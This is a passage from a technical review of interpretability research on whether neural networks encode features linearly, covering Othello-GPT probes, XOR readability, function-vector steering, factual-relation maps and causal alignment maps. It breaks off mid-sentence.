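After normalisation, a threshold of 0.58 on the extra entry separates the shells perfectly, whereas a linear probe on the original vectors was at chance. The extra entry works best when it is about as large as the activations. At a size of 1 the gap between the shells is 0.26, but at a size of 100 it is only about 0.00015. In full layer normalisation, the fixed component must also vary across entries, because subtracting the mean would remove a uniform one.

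The band code survives for a similar reason, because the rest of the activation vector serves as a reference. If the rest has length 10, the projections of 1 and 2 become 0.0995 and 0.196 after normalisation, still about a factor of two apart. But if the rest has length 20 on some input, B's projection becomes 0.0995, the same as A's was when the rest had length 10. A magnitude code after layer normalisation therefore has to use relative sizes, or the network has to keep the length of the rest of the vector steady. An onion decoder, which subtracts fixed amounts, would also need a reference.

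BERT normalises each layer's output, so the vectors that Hewitt and Manning probed already had a roughly standard size. BERT must therefore encode a word's depth in the parse tree in the size of one part of the vector relative to the rest. GPT-style models instead normalise a copy of the residual stream as input to each layer and leave the stream itself unnormalised, so its norm can vary from token to token.

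Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, tested what that norm contributes by altering activation vectors in the middle layers of Pythia-410M, a small GPT-style model. They either rescaled each vector or rotated it in a random direction, with both changes moving it the same distance. At a distance of 5, for vectors about 15 to 25 long, rotation raised the model's prediction loss by 3.76 and rescaling by 0.70. On a test of subject-verb agreement, however, rescaling cut accuracy by 20 points and rotation by less than 2. Vardhan and Teja suggest that direction mainly guides attention, while the norm encodes a word's depth in the sentence, which the model needs for agreement.

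The evidence that the norm encodes depth is weak. The correlation between them was 0.14, so depth explains about 2% of the variance in the norm. Rescaling reduced the correlation by 75%, but changing the norms at random would weaken any correlation with them. Rescaling can also do harm even if the norm has no meaning. Each layer reads the same normalised vector and adds the same update as before, but the residual stream it adds to is now longer or shorter, so the update has too little or too much effect.

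In TinyLlama, which uses RMSNorm, rescaling raised the loss about five times as much as rotation for small movements, the reverse of the pattern in Pythia. Vardhan and Teja suspect that the type of normalisation explains the difference, but RMSNorm and layer normalisation both discard overall scale, so something else about the models may be responsible. In Pythia, their part-of-speech probes scored 82.3% on the whole vector, 81.6% on the direction alone and 29.7% on the norm alone, where guessing would score 16.7%.

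## The Othello board: a code that looked nonlinear until the feature was redefined

Some of the transformer representations in the last section might turn out to be linear if someone tried the right linear probe. This happened with a transformer trained on the board game Othello. In 2022 it seemed to store the board in a nonlinear code, but within a year other researchers read the board with a linear probe by changing the labels the probe had to predict.

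### A network trained on lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore shows which squares are occupied, but not directly what colour each disc is now.

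In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only the sequence of squares played and learned to predict the next one. On new games its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check for memorisation, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training set. A network trained on the remaining games still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

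They then trained probes to label each square black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" is right about 53% of the time. The best linear probe reached 79.6% accuracy, only a few points more than a linear probe on a network with random weights (73.3%). An MLP probe reached 98.3%, compared with about 75% on the random network.

To test whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues edited its activation vectors by gradient descent until the MLP probe classified one chosen disc as the other colour. They made the edit at five successive layers and compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed, against 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked equally well for boards that no legal game can reach. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation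 "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

### Mine and yours instead of black and white

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network for whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). This table gives probe accuracy in percent at four of the eight points they measured, numbered from 0:

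| Probe | Point 1 | Point 3 | Point 5 | Point 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 74.8 | 75.0 | 74.9 | 74.8 |
| MLP, black/white/empty | 88.6 | 96.3 | 98.3 | 98.7 |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 94.8 | 98.3 | 99.4 | 99.6 |

With the new labels, the linear probe did better than the MLP probe had done with the old ones.

In their survey, Lee and colleagues summarise the contrast as 62–75% against 99%. The 62% comes from point 0, where the MLP probe got only 63%, so 75% is the fairer figure. A probe that identified every empty square but guessed the colour of each disc would score about the same. With 53% of squares empty, it would be right on 53 + 47/2, or about 76%, of squares. Empty squares are easy to read linearly because a square stays occupied once someone has played there. Nanda and colleagues identified them with 98.9% accuracy right after the first layer's attention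 heads. The black/white probe could therefore identify empty squares but captured almost nothing about colour.

They also replaced the gradient-descent edits with simple addition. To turn a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the activation vector at every layer. This left 0.10 errors per position, about the same as the earlier method's 0.12. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction left 0.02 errors per position, against 0.11 for the earlier method.

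### One disc in four situations

The relabelling works because a disc's colour depends on two things, whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let m be 1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The colour is then their product, with 1 for black and −1 for white:

| Disc | To move | m | t | Colour, m × t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | Black | 1 | 1 | 1 (black) |
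| Yours | Black | −1 | 1 | −1 (white) |
| Mine | White | 1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
| Yours | White | −1 | −1 | 1 (black) |

If a network stores m and t along two directions, a threshold on m identifies my discs. Colour is a form of XOR, so no weighted sum of m and t can identify it, as with the question-or-French example in the first section. Two ReLU neurons can compute it, because ReLU(m + t) + ReLU(−m − t) is 2 for black and 0 for white. Li and colleagues' MLP probe could do this calculation itself.

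Conversely, if a network stored colour and turn, a linear probe could read black and white but would fail on "mine".

The choice of training positions matters as much as the choice of labels. When black is to move, t is always 1, so "mine" and "black" are the same. A black/white probe trained only on those positions would do as well on them as the mine/yours probe, but it would get the colour of every disc wrong on positions with white to move.

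This account also explains why the gradient-descent edits worked. An edit can change how the MLP probe classifies a disc by changing either m or t. But legal moves depend only on which discs are mine and which are yours, so changing t alone should leave the network's predictions unchanged. The predictions did change as expected, so the edits must mostly have changed m. The experiment was good evidence that the network uses its representation of the board, but it couldn't show whether that representation was linear.

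*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) gives a reason to expect the mine/yours code. The network has to predict moves for black and white alternately, and the rules for a legal move are the same for both once the discs are labelled "mine" and "yours". A black/white code would need two versions of every rule. Nanda and colleagues found that some attention heads attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others only to the opponent's, which fits this explanation.

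A drawback of the mine/yours code is that every disc except the ones just flipped switches label after each move. A recurrent network that kept this board in its state would have to rewrite nearly all of it at every step. A transformer works out the board from the list of moves at each position, so the switching adds little computation.

### Later work on board-game networks

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) tested whether the code depends on the rules of one game. In one Othello variant, only the outermost trapped discs change colour. In another, trapped discs disappear, and a move is legal if it is next to one of the player's own discs. Linear probes for mine, yours and empty worked for every variant. In networks trained on two games at once, the directions learned from standard Othello changed the predicted moves in the other game almost as well as that game's own directions.

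They also trained a network on standard Othello and a copy in which every square had a different, scrambled token. Probe directions for the same square in the two games averaged a cosine similarity of about 0.03, as unrelated directions would. Applying a single rotation to the activation space at each layer raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions aligned in the same way. A probe trained on one game would therefore fail on the other without the rotation, even though both codes are linear.

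Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for structure among the linear directions. An ordinary linear probe for the whole board has 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three labels. Their probe instead learns a vector r of 52 numbers for each square and a vector f of two numbers for each label. A linear map turns the activation vector into a table B with 52 rows and two columns, and the score for a label on a square is rᵀ·B·f. This probe reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary probe. A standard low-rank compression of the ordinary probe to the same size reached 85%.

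The squares' vectors also reflected the layout of the board. About 60% of each square's nearest neighbours among these vectors were its neighbours on the board, far more than in two control probes. This shows that a list of separate directions can leave out how they are related, but the board code is still linear, because each score is a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest that linear directions may be projections of a richer structure, but they don't claim that Othello-GPT computes with such products.

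In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that linear probes could also separate legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish three kinds of illegal move. They also give a reason to be cautious about what a readable board shows. Li and colleagues had trained a second network on about 112,000 championship games, and their MLP probe read its board with up to 90.6% accuracy. But Vafa and colleagues later found that a network trained on championship games can accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board. Replacing a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones made it produce mostly invalid games.

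*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) still uses absolute colours as labels, as Li and colleagues did, when it trains linear probes on chess networks. If those networks store pieces as mine and yours, the probes would underestimate how much of the board the networks represent. Training a probe jointly with the network, as that work does in some cases, might avoid this by pushing the network towards the chosen labels.

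### When a change of labels is a fair defence

A failed linear probe can mean that the researcher chose the wrong feature, and checking this can be quick. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda estimates that the core of the work took about 20 hours.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Harding and Icard call a reversible change of variables, such as this relabelling, a translation. One of their examples keeps the first of two yes/no variables and replaces the second with a variable that records whether the two are equal. Going from (turn, mine) to (turn, colour) is exactly this change, since a disc is black when "black to move" and "mine" are both true or both false. Both descriptions contain the same information, but "mine" has the advantage that adding one fixed vector changes it, whatever the turn.

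Nanda and colleagues make a similar point with gravity. Suppose a network computes the force between two objects, and one neuron holds the square of the distance between them. The neuron can be described as a nonlinear code for distance or a linear code for squared distance, and the formula for gravity uses the square. The same question of how to define the feature applies to Hewitt and Manning's use of squared length for a word's depth in a sentence.

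But if researchers can redefine features however they like, any code becomes linear. In the onion code, a researcher could call the coefficient of a token c the feature, since it is linearly readable by construction. It would still take a nonlinear step to work out from a coefficient of 0.224 that c fills the third and fourth places. The mine/yours labels are a better redefinition because they follow from the rules of the game, one change covers all 64 squares, and adding the new directions had the predicted effect on moves.

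Csordás and colleagues tried a reasonable relabelling of this kind when they searched for pairs of neighbouring tokens. It worked for their medium-sized recurrent networks but failed for those with 64-entry hidden states, and no other relabelling has worked for those. A failed search can't rule out a better choice of feature, but for the toy model there is also a proof that no linear readout gives the second token.

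### XORs that a linear probe can read

In large language models, a linear probe can often read the XOR of two features that the model stores linearly, which the explanation of the Othello result assumes is impossible. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, tested Rohin Shah's claim that a model with linear directions for two features will tend to have one for their XOR too, even without an obvious use for it. Marks expected to refute the claim, but his experiments on LLaMA-2-13B supported it.

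The proof that no weighted sum gives an XOR assumes that the state contains only the two features. If a and b are each 0 or 1, their XOR is a + b − 2ab, so a third entry containing the product ab makes the XOR linear in the state. Even if that entry is only 0.01 × ab, a probe can compute the XOR with weights of 1, 1 and −200. The large weight also multiplies any noise in the entry. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.001, the probe is right 99% of the time, but at 0.01 it is right only about 60% of the time.

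Replies to the post disagreed about where such an entry would come from. One explanation is interference. If the same attention heads or neurons help compute a and b, the network will represent a slightly differently when b is present, and that difference acts like the small third entry. Another explanation is that the network computes many combinations early because some will be useful later. Marks thought any explanation based on usefulness would have to take this form, since the XORs he tested seemed useless for predicting text.

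The evidence in the replies is mixed. One person who ran a similar test on another model got over 90% accuracy on the separate features and at most 75% on their XOR. A probe that outputs "a or b" also gets 75%, because it is right on three of the four combinations. Another person reported that probes on Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, exceeded 75% only in its last layer and at one stage of training. Some of Marks's own probes scored below 50%, which he traced to a small dataset where the training and test examples were not independent. He later ran a larger test to check this.

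Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the strongest version of the claim, that the XOR of any two features is linearly readable. A piece's colour is the XOR of whether it is "mine" and whose turn it is. Othello-GPT makes "mine" linearly readable, and the MLP probe's success means that its activations also contain whose turn it is. Yet Nanda and colleagues' linear probes for colour never scored above 75%. Li and colleagues' linear probes reached 79.6%, which may reflect a faint linear trace of colour, or only that some squares are black more often than white. XORs may become linearly readable only in some networks, or only for some pairs of features.

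Where XORs of features are readable, a successful linear probe is harder to interpret, because the network may never use the direction the probe found. Marks also described a risk for probes that detect true statements. If every training example is about geography, the XOR of "true" and "about geography" is exactly the opposite of "true", so the probe can learn either direction. On other subjects the XOR is the same as "true", and a probe that relied on it would get its answers backwards. One reply argued that directions for basic features are usually stronger than those for their XORs, which would explain why probes often do transfer to new subjects. Marks accepted that this would weaken the problem but thought it would not remove it. Adding statements on other subjects to the training data would stop the probe from using this XOR, but the researcher would also have to vary every other feature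 that happened to be constant.

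## Searches for nonlinear codes in pretrained language models

The recurrent networks and Othello-GPT each learned one small task, so researchers knew which variables to look for. Models trained on general text hold an unknown number of variables, and the evidence for nonlinear codes in them is much weaker. In August 2025, Geiger and colleagues wrote that there was "no known example" of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable nonlinearly. A causal variable is a quantity the network computes and uses, such as a running total. They knew about the onion code and the circle of weekdays, but the first came from small recurrent networks, and they count the second as a linear feature with more than one dimension.

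The statement partly reflects how people have searched. Geiger and colleagues list work on eight kinds of task, including arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and syntax, and point out that all of it assumes linear transformations are enough to find the variable. In such a search, the only sign of a nonlinear variable would be a failure to find it.

### What a positive example would need

A convincing example needs evidence that the information is present in the activation vector, that no linear readout can extract it, and that the model uses it in that nonlinear form. Geiger and colleagues give criteria for representation that cover the first and third of these. They say a state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the state can be wrong. Researchers can test the last condition by setting the variable to a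 false value and checking whether the output goes wrong in the matching way, as Li and colleagues did by flipping discs in Othello-GPT.

Supporting the middle claim requires training linear probes at several layers with sensible labels. Csordás and colleagues came close to supporting all three claims for GRUs with 64 hidden units.

### The papers cited for nonlinear encoding

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, are more confident than Geiger and colleagues. They refer to "growing evidence" that networks encode information nonlinearly, and cite ten papers as support for this or for representations that may go beyond the linear representation hypothesis. They don't discuss what each paper found, and several are not the kind of example Geiger and colleagues had in mind.

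Research on nonlinear codes includes Csordás and colleagues' onion code, White and colleagues' work on syntax in BERT, and Engels and colleagues' weekday circle. It also includes a 2025 benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, apparently the same paper that Geiger and colleagues cite as an example of linear readout.

Three others concern numbers. Levy and Geva study base-10 digits, Kantamneni and Tegmark study trigonometry in addition, and Feucht and colleagues study base-10 addition with cyclic concepts. Such codes can look linear or nonlinear depending on the probe. Suppose a model stores a number n from 0 to 99 as a point on a circle, (cos 3.6n°, sin 3.6n°). A linear probe that predicts n as a quantity explains only about 61% of its variance, because 99 and 0 are neighbours on the circle. An MLP probe could explain nearly all of it. But, as with the weekdays, a linear probe with one output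 for each number identifies every n exactly, although the correct number scores only 0.002 higher than its neighbours, so a little noise would cause errors.

Better performance from an MLP regression than from a linear one is therefore weak evidence against linearity, at least until someone has also tried a linear classifier.

An intervention can have the predicted effect without showing that the model uses the variable. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, linear alignment maps passed intervention tests by connecting directions that the model itself does not connect.

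### Function vectors and the output-vocabulary readout

The broadest recent search for such gaps, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026), extracted function vectors, which are directions that make a model carry out a task, from the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. The 12 tasks included giving a word's opposite, naming a country's capital, forming a plural and naming a word's first letter. Each task had eight prompt templates, such as "The capital of {X} is" and "capital({X}) =".

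Nadaf computed a function vector by averaging the activation vectors at the last token over 15 inputs with worked examples of the task, then subtracting the average over 15 inputs without examples. Adding this vector to the activation vector of a new prompt, at some layer and strength, often made the model do the task. Average accuracy was 0.85 to 1.00 for plurals and 0.82 to 0.98 for past tenses. Accuracy at naming the category a thing belongs to varied much more, from 0.09 in base Llama to 0.90 in base Gemma. These scores use the best layer and strength for each case, so they are somewhat inflated.

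The vectors usually worked on other templates. In base Llama, the vector for opposites scored 0.74 both on its own template and on the others, while the vector for Spanish translation fell from 0.83 to 0.66. Once the task was known, how closely two templates' vectors pointed in the same direction explained at most 1.1 percentage points of extra variance in transfer.

Nadaf then tested whether the answer was readable from the same models' activations without steering. The logit lens applies the model's own output layer to an activation vector from an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did not exist. A task counted as readable if the correct token was among the ten highest-scoring ones for more than 10% of examples at the best layer. Steering needed an accuracy above 10% to count as a success. The 72 combinations of task and model came out as follows:

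| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens reads the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens misses the answer | 10 | 1 |

Surprisingly, steering worked in ten cases where the answer was not readable. For capitals in base Llama, steering at layer 4 reached an accuracy of 0.88, while the lens never exceeded 0.056. (Another table gives 0.665 as the steering accuracy for this case, so 0.88 may come from the best template.) The appendix contradicts Nadaf's claim that steering matched or beat the lens for every task on every model. For Spanish translation in base Mistral, for example, the lens scored 1.00 and steering 0.92.

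An answer that the logit lens misses may still be encoded linearly, because the lens reads each token along one fixed direction and the answer may lie along another. Suppose an activation vector has two entries, with the answer (1 or −1) in the second, and the output layer reads only the first. The lens misses the answer, but a linear probe with weights (0, 1) recovers it perfectly.

Nadaf also used a tuned lens, which adjusts each activation vector before passing it to the output layer. This version could only rescale and shift each entry separately, so it could not move the answer from the second entry to the first. It recovered one of the 14 cases in that analysis. The analysis probably counted more cases because it scored the sentiment task differently. Nadaf did not train a linear probe.

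There is also a problem with what the lens was scoring. At a model's last layer, the logit lens gives the model's output. After steering, the lens ranked the correct capital in base Llama's top ten for at most 7.8% of examples, at any layer and for any template. If the last layer was measured, as it was without steering, the steered model named the right capital most of the time even though its output layer rarely ranked the expected token in the top ten.

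The scoring rules could produce this mismatch. Steering counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in a generated text of up to five tokens, while the lens test checked only the next token. A model that put a space, a quotation mark or "the" before the answer would pass the steering test and fail the lens test. For first letters, the lens test checked for the letter without a space before it, but a model continuing "The first letter of apple is" might well produce a token that includes the space. If so, some of the ten cases involve no hidden information.

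The function vectors themselves also looked meaningless through the lens. Their 50 highest-scoring tokens were mostly fragments, even when steering accuracy was above 0.90. Nadaf takes this as evidence that a function vector is an instruction such as "give the capital" and not an answer. This interpretation is reasonable and doesn't require a nonlinear code, because one vector that works for every country couldn't point towards any particular capital, and adding it is a linear intervention.

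### What the MLP probe recovered

For a stronger test, Nadaf trained MLP probes with 1,024 hidden neurons on every other layer. He trained each probe on 80% of a task's inputs and tested how well it predicted the answer token for the rest. A control probe used the same architecture and activations, but with the answers shuffled between inputs. An answer counted as recovered if the real probe's top-ten accuracy was at least 0.10 and beat the control's by at least 0.05.

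By this rule, the MLP probe recovered five of the ten cases:

| Model and task | Logit lens | MLP probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base, capital | 0.056 | 0.396 | 0.125 |
| Llama base, category | 0.023 | 0.441 | 0.184 |
| Llama instruct, first letter | 0.047 | 0.493 | 0.309 |
| Gemma instruct, first letter | 0.081 | 0.912 | 0.346 |
| Mistral instruct, capital | 0.056 | 0.118 | 0.007 |

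The control probe's score on first letters is about chance for ten guesses from 26 letters (10/26, or 0.38). Gemma's 0.912 is well above that, so its activations contain the first letter. The MLP probe learns from labels which token stands for which letter, so a mismatch over spaces would not affect it, and the same would be true of a linear probe. Nadaf describes the five cases as nonlinearly encoded, but the comparison is between a trained probe and an untrained lens, so training alone could explain the improvement. The MLP experiment took 58 minutes on one graphics processor, and a linear probe would have added little computing time.

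The two capital results are also odd because a probe trained on 72 of the 90 countries never sees most of the other 18 capitals as labels, since nearly every country has its own capital. The probe has almost no way to predict a held-out capital unless that capital shares its first token with one in the training set, as San José and San Salvador might. This explains why the MLP probe scored 0.000 on capitals in base Gemma, where the logit lens scored 0.933. The probe also scored 0.000 on Gemma's plurals and past tenses, where the lens did well. Mistral's recovered case is 17 correct examples out of 144, equivalent to about two countries with eight templates each.

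The best-known false positive exposed by the control task involved object colours. The MLP probe's top-ten accuracy of 0.82 to 0.88 across all six models would look like a clear success without the control probe, which scored 0.88 to 0.99. There are only about eight colours, so a probe can include nearly all of them in its ten guesses without using any information about the object. In four of the six models, the real probe scored exactly 0.882, or 15 of 17 held-out objects. A fixed list of colours would get the same score if two objects had unusual answers that were not on the list.

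Nadaf was right to reject these results as evidence of colour information, but went too far in treating them as evidence that it is absent. In three of the models the control scored above 0.95, so even a perfect probe could not have beaten it by the required 0.05. In base Gemma, the logit lens ranked the right colour among its top ten tokens for 73% of examples. Top-one accuracy would have been a better measure, since a lens that listed the same colours for every example could score well on top-ten accuracy but not on top-one.

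Three of the five cases that remained "invisible to every decoder" are object colours. The other two are first letters in base Llama, where the real probe beat the control by 0.02, and synonyms in Mistral instruct, where neither probe reached 0.05. The decoders may have failed because the model had not computed the answer in a prompt without examples. The function vector might cause the model to compute it.

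For the stronger cases, Nadaf shows that the information is present. The study doesn't test whether a linear probe could read it, and doesn't intervene on anything the MLP probe found.

### Relations that are linear only when they are common

Factual relations are a clearer example of linear structure that breaks down in some cases. Hernandez and colleagues had found that one linear map could approximate how a model gets from a country to its largest city for over 80% of countries, but from a star to its constellation for under 30% of stars. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025), Merullo, Smith and colleagues asked whether training data explains the difference.

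The method approximates the network's computation between two hidden states as o ≈ W·s + b. Here s is a middle-layer hidden state for the subject, such as "Miles Davis", and o is the final hidden state, from which the model predicts the object, "trumpet". The matrix W contains the network's local slopes, averaged over eight examples of the relation. Merullo and colleagues rescale W for each relation because the raw average underestimates the slope.

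They checked the map by using it to edit the subject's state so that the model should give another example's answer, such as "guitar" for Miles Davis. Causality is the share of these edits that succeed. They measured it for 24 relations in GPT-J and two sizes of OLMo, and counted how often each subject and object appeared together in the training text. They could do this at several points during OLMo's training.

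In the OLMo models, causality correlated more strongly with how often the subject and object appeared together (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). Causality averaged above 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times in OLMo 7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo 1B. It made little difference whether the pairs reached these counts early or late in training. The larger models seem to need fewer examples, but Merullo and colleagues caution that three models are too few to be sure.

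The relation between stars and their constellations is the most interesting case for nonlinear codes. With five examples in the prompt, OLMo 7B named the right constellation 84% of the time, but its causality, the success rate of edits through the linear map, was 44%. Stars and their constellations appeared together about 21 times on average in the training data. Of the 24 relations, only this one and the one linking products to companies had accuracy far above causality. In the final model, accuracy and causality were within 11 percentage points of each other on average. Merullo and colleagues say it is an open question how models recall the two exceptions.

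The model must encode the constellation somewhere, because it answers correctly, but the map's failure doesn't show that the encoding is nonlinear. A map made from local slopes can fail when the subjects are far apart, even if the model's computation is simple. For a network that computes s², the slope at s = 1 gives the approximation 2s − 1. At s = 1.1 this gives 1.2, close to the true 1.21, but at s = 3 it gives 5 instead of 9.

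The model could also have memorised each star separately. One neuron might detect Betelgeuse by its direction and write "Orion", and another might detect Vega and write "Lyra". Weighted sums could read every step, but no single matrix would map all stars, including those outside the eight examples, to their constellations. The study tests whether a relation has one shared linear map, which is a stricter requirement than linear readability.

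The link to frequency is also a correlation. Merullo and colleagues did not retrain a model with more sentences about stars, and they acknowledge that current methods might find linear structure more easily for common concepts. The pattern does carry over between models. A predictor trained on causality and related scores from OLMo estimated how often objects appeared in GPT-J's training data to within a factor of ten in 65% of cases, compared with 42% for a predictor that used only answer probabilities.

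### State tracking and the failure of single-direction tests

*Refit the Probe* found that linear probes did well on parity and bracket nesting depth in small networks, and it extended these tasks to pretrained models. It fine-tuned Mamba-130M, a recurrent-style model, and Pythia-160M, a transformer, on both tasks. Pythia-410M learned only the bracket task. The fine-tuning replaced the models' input and output layers, so only the layers in between came from pretraining.

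Linear probes could read the state, so the study tested whether the models used what the probes read. The usual test removes the probe's direction from the activation vector and measures the drop in accuracy. In pretrained Mamba, this lowered accuracy on parity by only 0.02%. One might conclude that the model ignores the linear direction and relies on some other code.

Removing one direction doesn't remove the information if the network also stores it elsewhere. For example, if a network stores a value y twice, as h = (y, y), a probe may read only the first entry. Removing that entry leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second. In the study, probes retrained after the original directions were removed recovered their accuracy in every case checked. For bracket depth in a small transformer, accuracy was 1.000 before the removal and 1.000 after retraining.

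A stricter test trains a linear probe, removes its direction, and repeats until no linear probe does better than chance. Deleting all of these directions while the model runs lowered relative accuracy by 0.71 and 0.89 in the two pretrained models, while deleting random sets of the same size lowered it by less than 0.03. For parity in Mamba, which had seemed irrelevant in the single-direction test, the deletion removed almost all of the relative accuracy.

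The state is linearly readable and the models depend on the directions that carry it, which is the opposite of what a search for nonlinear codes needs to find. If a nonlinear copy existed in other directions, it was not enough to preserve most of the accuracy when those directions were deleted. The test can't distinguish linear from nonlinear codes that share directions, because deleting an onion code's directions would also delete all its layers. *Refit the Probe* leaves removing nonlinearly encoded quantities as an open problem.

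Probe results also depend on the layer. In the small networks, linear probes read bracket depth perfectly from the transformer's first layer, while Mamba and the recurrent networks built it up gradually. On parity, probes did poorly on Mamba's early layers and almost perfectly on its last, while the transformer accumulated the state over several layers. A linear probe that fails at one layer may therefore succeed at a later one. In the pretrained models, probes did best several blocks after the layer where removing a single direction did the most damage, so testing a model only at its most readable layer could miss where it uses the information.

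### Where linear probes keep up

Few studies directly compare linear and MLP probes on general tasks in large models. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, compared the two on sentences such as "The cup is above the table", using 61 objects and six spatial relations. In an instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters, linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly and performed as well as MLP probes.

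This is an easy test for a linear probe, because the sentence contains the relation word and the probe only has to detect which word the model read. The evidence that relation vectors combine by addition is more mixed. Tehenan and colleagues added the average vectors for "above" and "right", compared the sum with the average vector for "above and right", and did the same for the other diagonals. The two vectors were about 67 degrees apart on average in the full activation space, but only 6 degrees apart after projection onto the few directions with the most variance. Tehenan and colleagues also report that adding the relation vectors steers the model's answers, which supports the claim that the model uses them.

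The result in Jia and Mu's *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) is harder to classify. They inserted an error into a model's written reasoning and made it continue from there. The model could ignore the error, correct it explicitly or follow it to a wrong answer. Linear and MLP probes on Gemma 2 9B's hidden states predicted which of these would happen much more accurately than always guessing the most common outcome.

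Adding vectors along the linear probe's directions barely changed the model's behaviour. In 11,556 attempts with one direction at a time, no layer or strength reliably switched the model from one behaviour to another. Using eight directions together changed about 25% of the cases in which the model followed the error.

The probe may detect something that goes along with the behaviour, such as the difficulty of the question, which Jia and Mu found to be by far the strongest predictor of whether the model follows an error. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the model uses a nonlinear code and the probe reads a linear projection of it. The choice of labels also matters a great deal. Replacing keyword-based labels with another model's judgements cut the same probe's accuracy on the same activations from 99.9% to 75.0%.

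Their comparison of probes could also miss some nonlinear codes. Before training the probes, they compressed the activations from 10,752 numbers to the 128 directions with the most variance. This would discard a weak signal in a low-variance direction, so linear and MLP probes could perform similarly on the compressed activations but differently on the originals.

### Which studies support all three claims

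| Study and case | Information present | Linear readout fails | Model uses a nonlinear form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadaf, first letters and categories | Yes, in the clearer cases | Logit lens failed, no linear probe trained | Not tested |
| Merullo and colleagues, constellations | Yes, from the model's answers | One shared linear map failed, no linear probe trained | Not tested |
| *Refit the Probe*, parity and brackets | Yes | No | Accuracy depends on linearly readable directions |
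| Tehenan and colleagues, spatial relations | Yes | No | Steering supports a linear form |
| Jia and Mu, response to errors | Yes | No | Linear steering mostly failed, no nonlinear test |

None of these studies establishes all three claims. The papers on numbers in Sutter and colleagues' list may contain better candidates, but a circular code for digits would be a two-dimensional linear feature under Geiger and colleagues' definition. Their 2025 statement therefore still seems to hold as of October 2026.

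Constellations are the best place to look for a counterexample, because the model answers correctly and a linear method has failed. The missing test is to train linear and MLP probes on OLMo 7B's hidden states for many stars, holding out some stars from every constellation and using control labels for both probes. If only the MLP probe succeeded, the next step would be to edit the hidden states to encode a different constellation in the nonlinear form the probe found, and check whether the model's answer changed to match.

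## Flexible alignment maps that match any network to any algorithm

Even a successful nonlinear edit of the kind proposed for the constellations would not by itself show that the network uses the variable, because the edit could also succeed on one that doesn't. The edit needs a function that translates hidden states into variables and back, and a flexible enough function can make it work on either network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under five assumptions, such a function exists for any network and any algorithm that solves the same task.

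### What an alignment map does

To test whether a network carries out an algorithm, researchers write the algorithm as a graph of variables, each computed from earlier ones. In the hierarchical equality task, for example, the input is two pairs of items, and the answer is yes if the items match in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm records whether the left pair matches and whether the right pair matches, then compares the two records.

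Geiger and colleagues describe a small hand-built network that does this for items that are 0 or 1. Its first hidden layer has four neurons:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

The left pair is equal exactly when h₁ and h₂ are both zero. The later layers output yes when h₁ + h₂ equals h₃ + h₄. For the base input (1, 1, 0, 1), the hidden state is (0, 0, 0, 1) and the output is no. For the source input (1, 0, 1, 1), the hidden state is (1, 0, 0, 0). Copying h₁ and h₂ from the source into the base gives (1, 0, 0, 1), which changes the output to yes. The algorithm gives the same answer, because both pairs now count as unequal.

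Every such swap in this network agrees with the algorithm, and each record has its own neurons, so the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network in a strict sense. When variables are spread over many neurons, an alignment map φ first turns the layer's activation vector into a new list of numbers of the same length. DAS uses a rotation for this step, but φ can be any invertible function. The swap copies the numbers assigned to the variable from φ(h_source) into φ(h_base), then applies φ⁻¹ to turn the result back into an activation vector.

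As in DAS, training adjusts φ and not the network, and the IIA measures how often the outputs match the algorithm's. The procedure does not check the assigned numbers directly, so researchers infer from matching outputs that those numbers encode the variable.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Sutter and colleagues require only that φ is invertible and acts on one layer at a time. They prove that some φ then makes every swap match the algorithm, provided that

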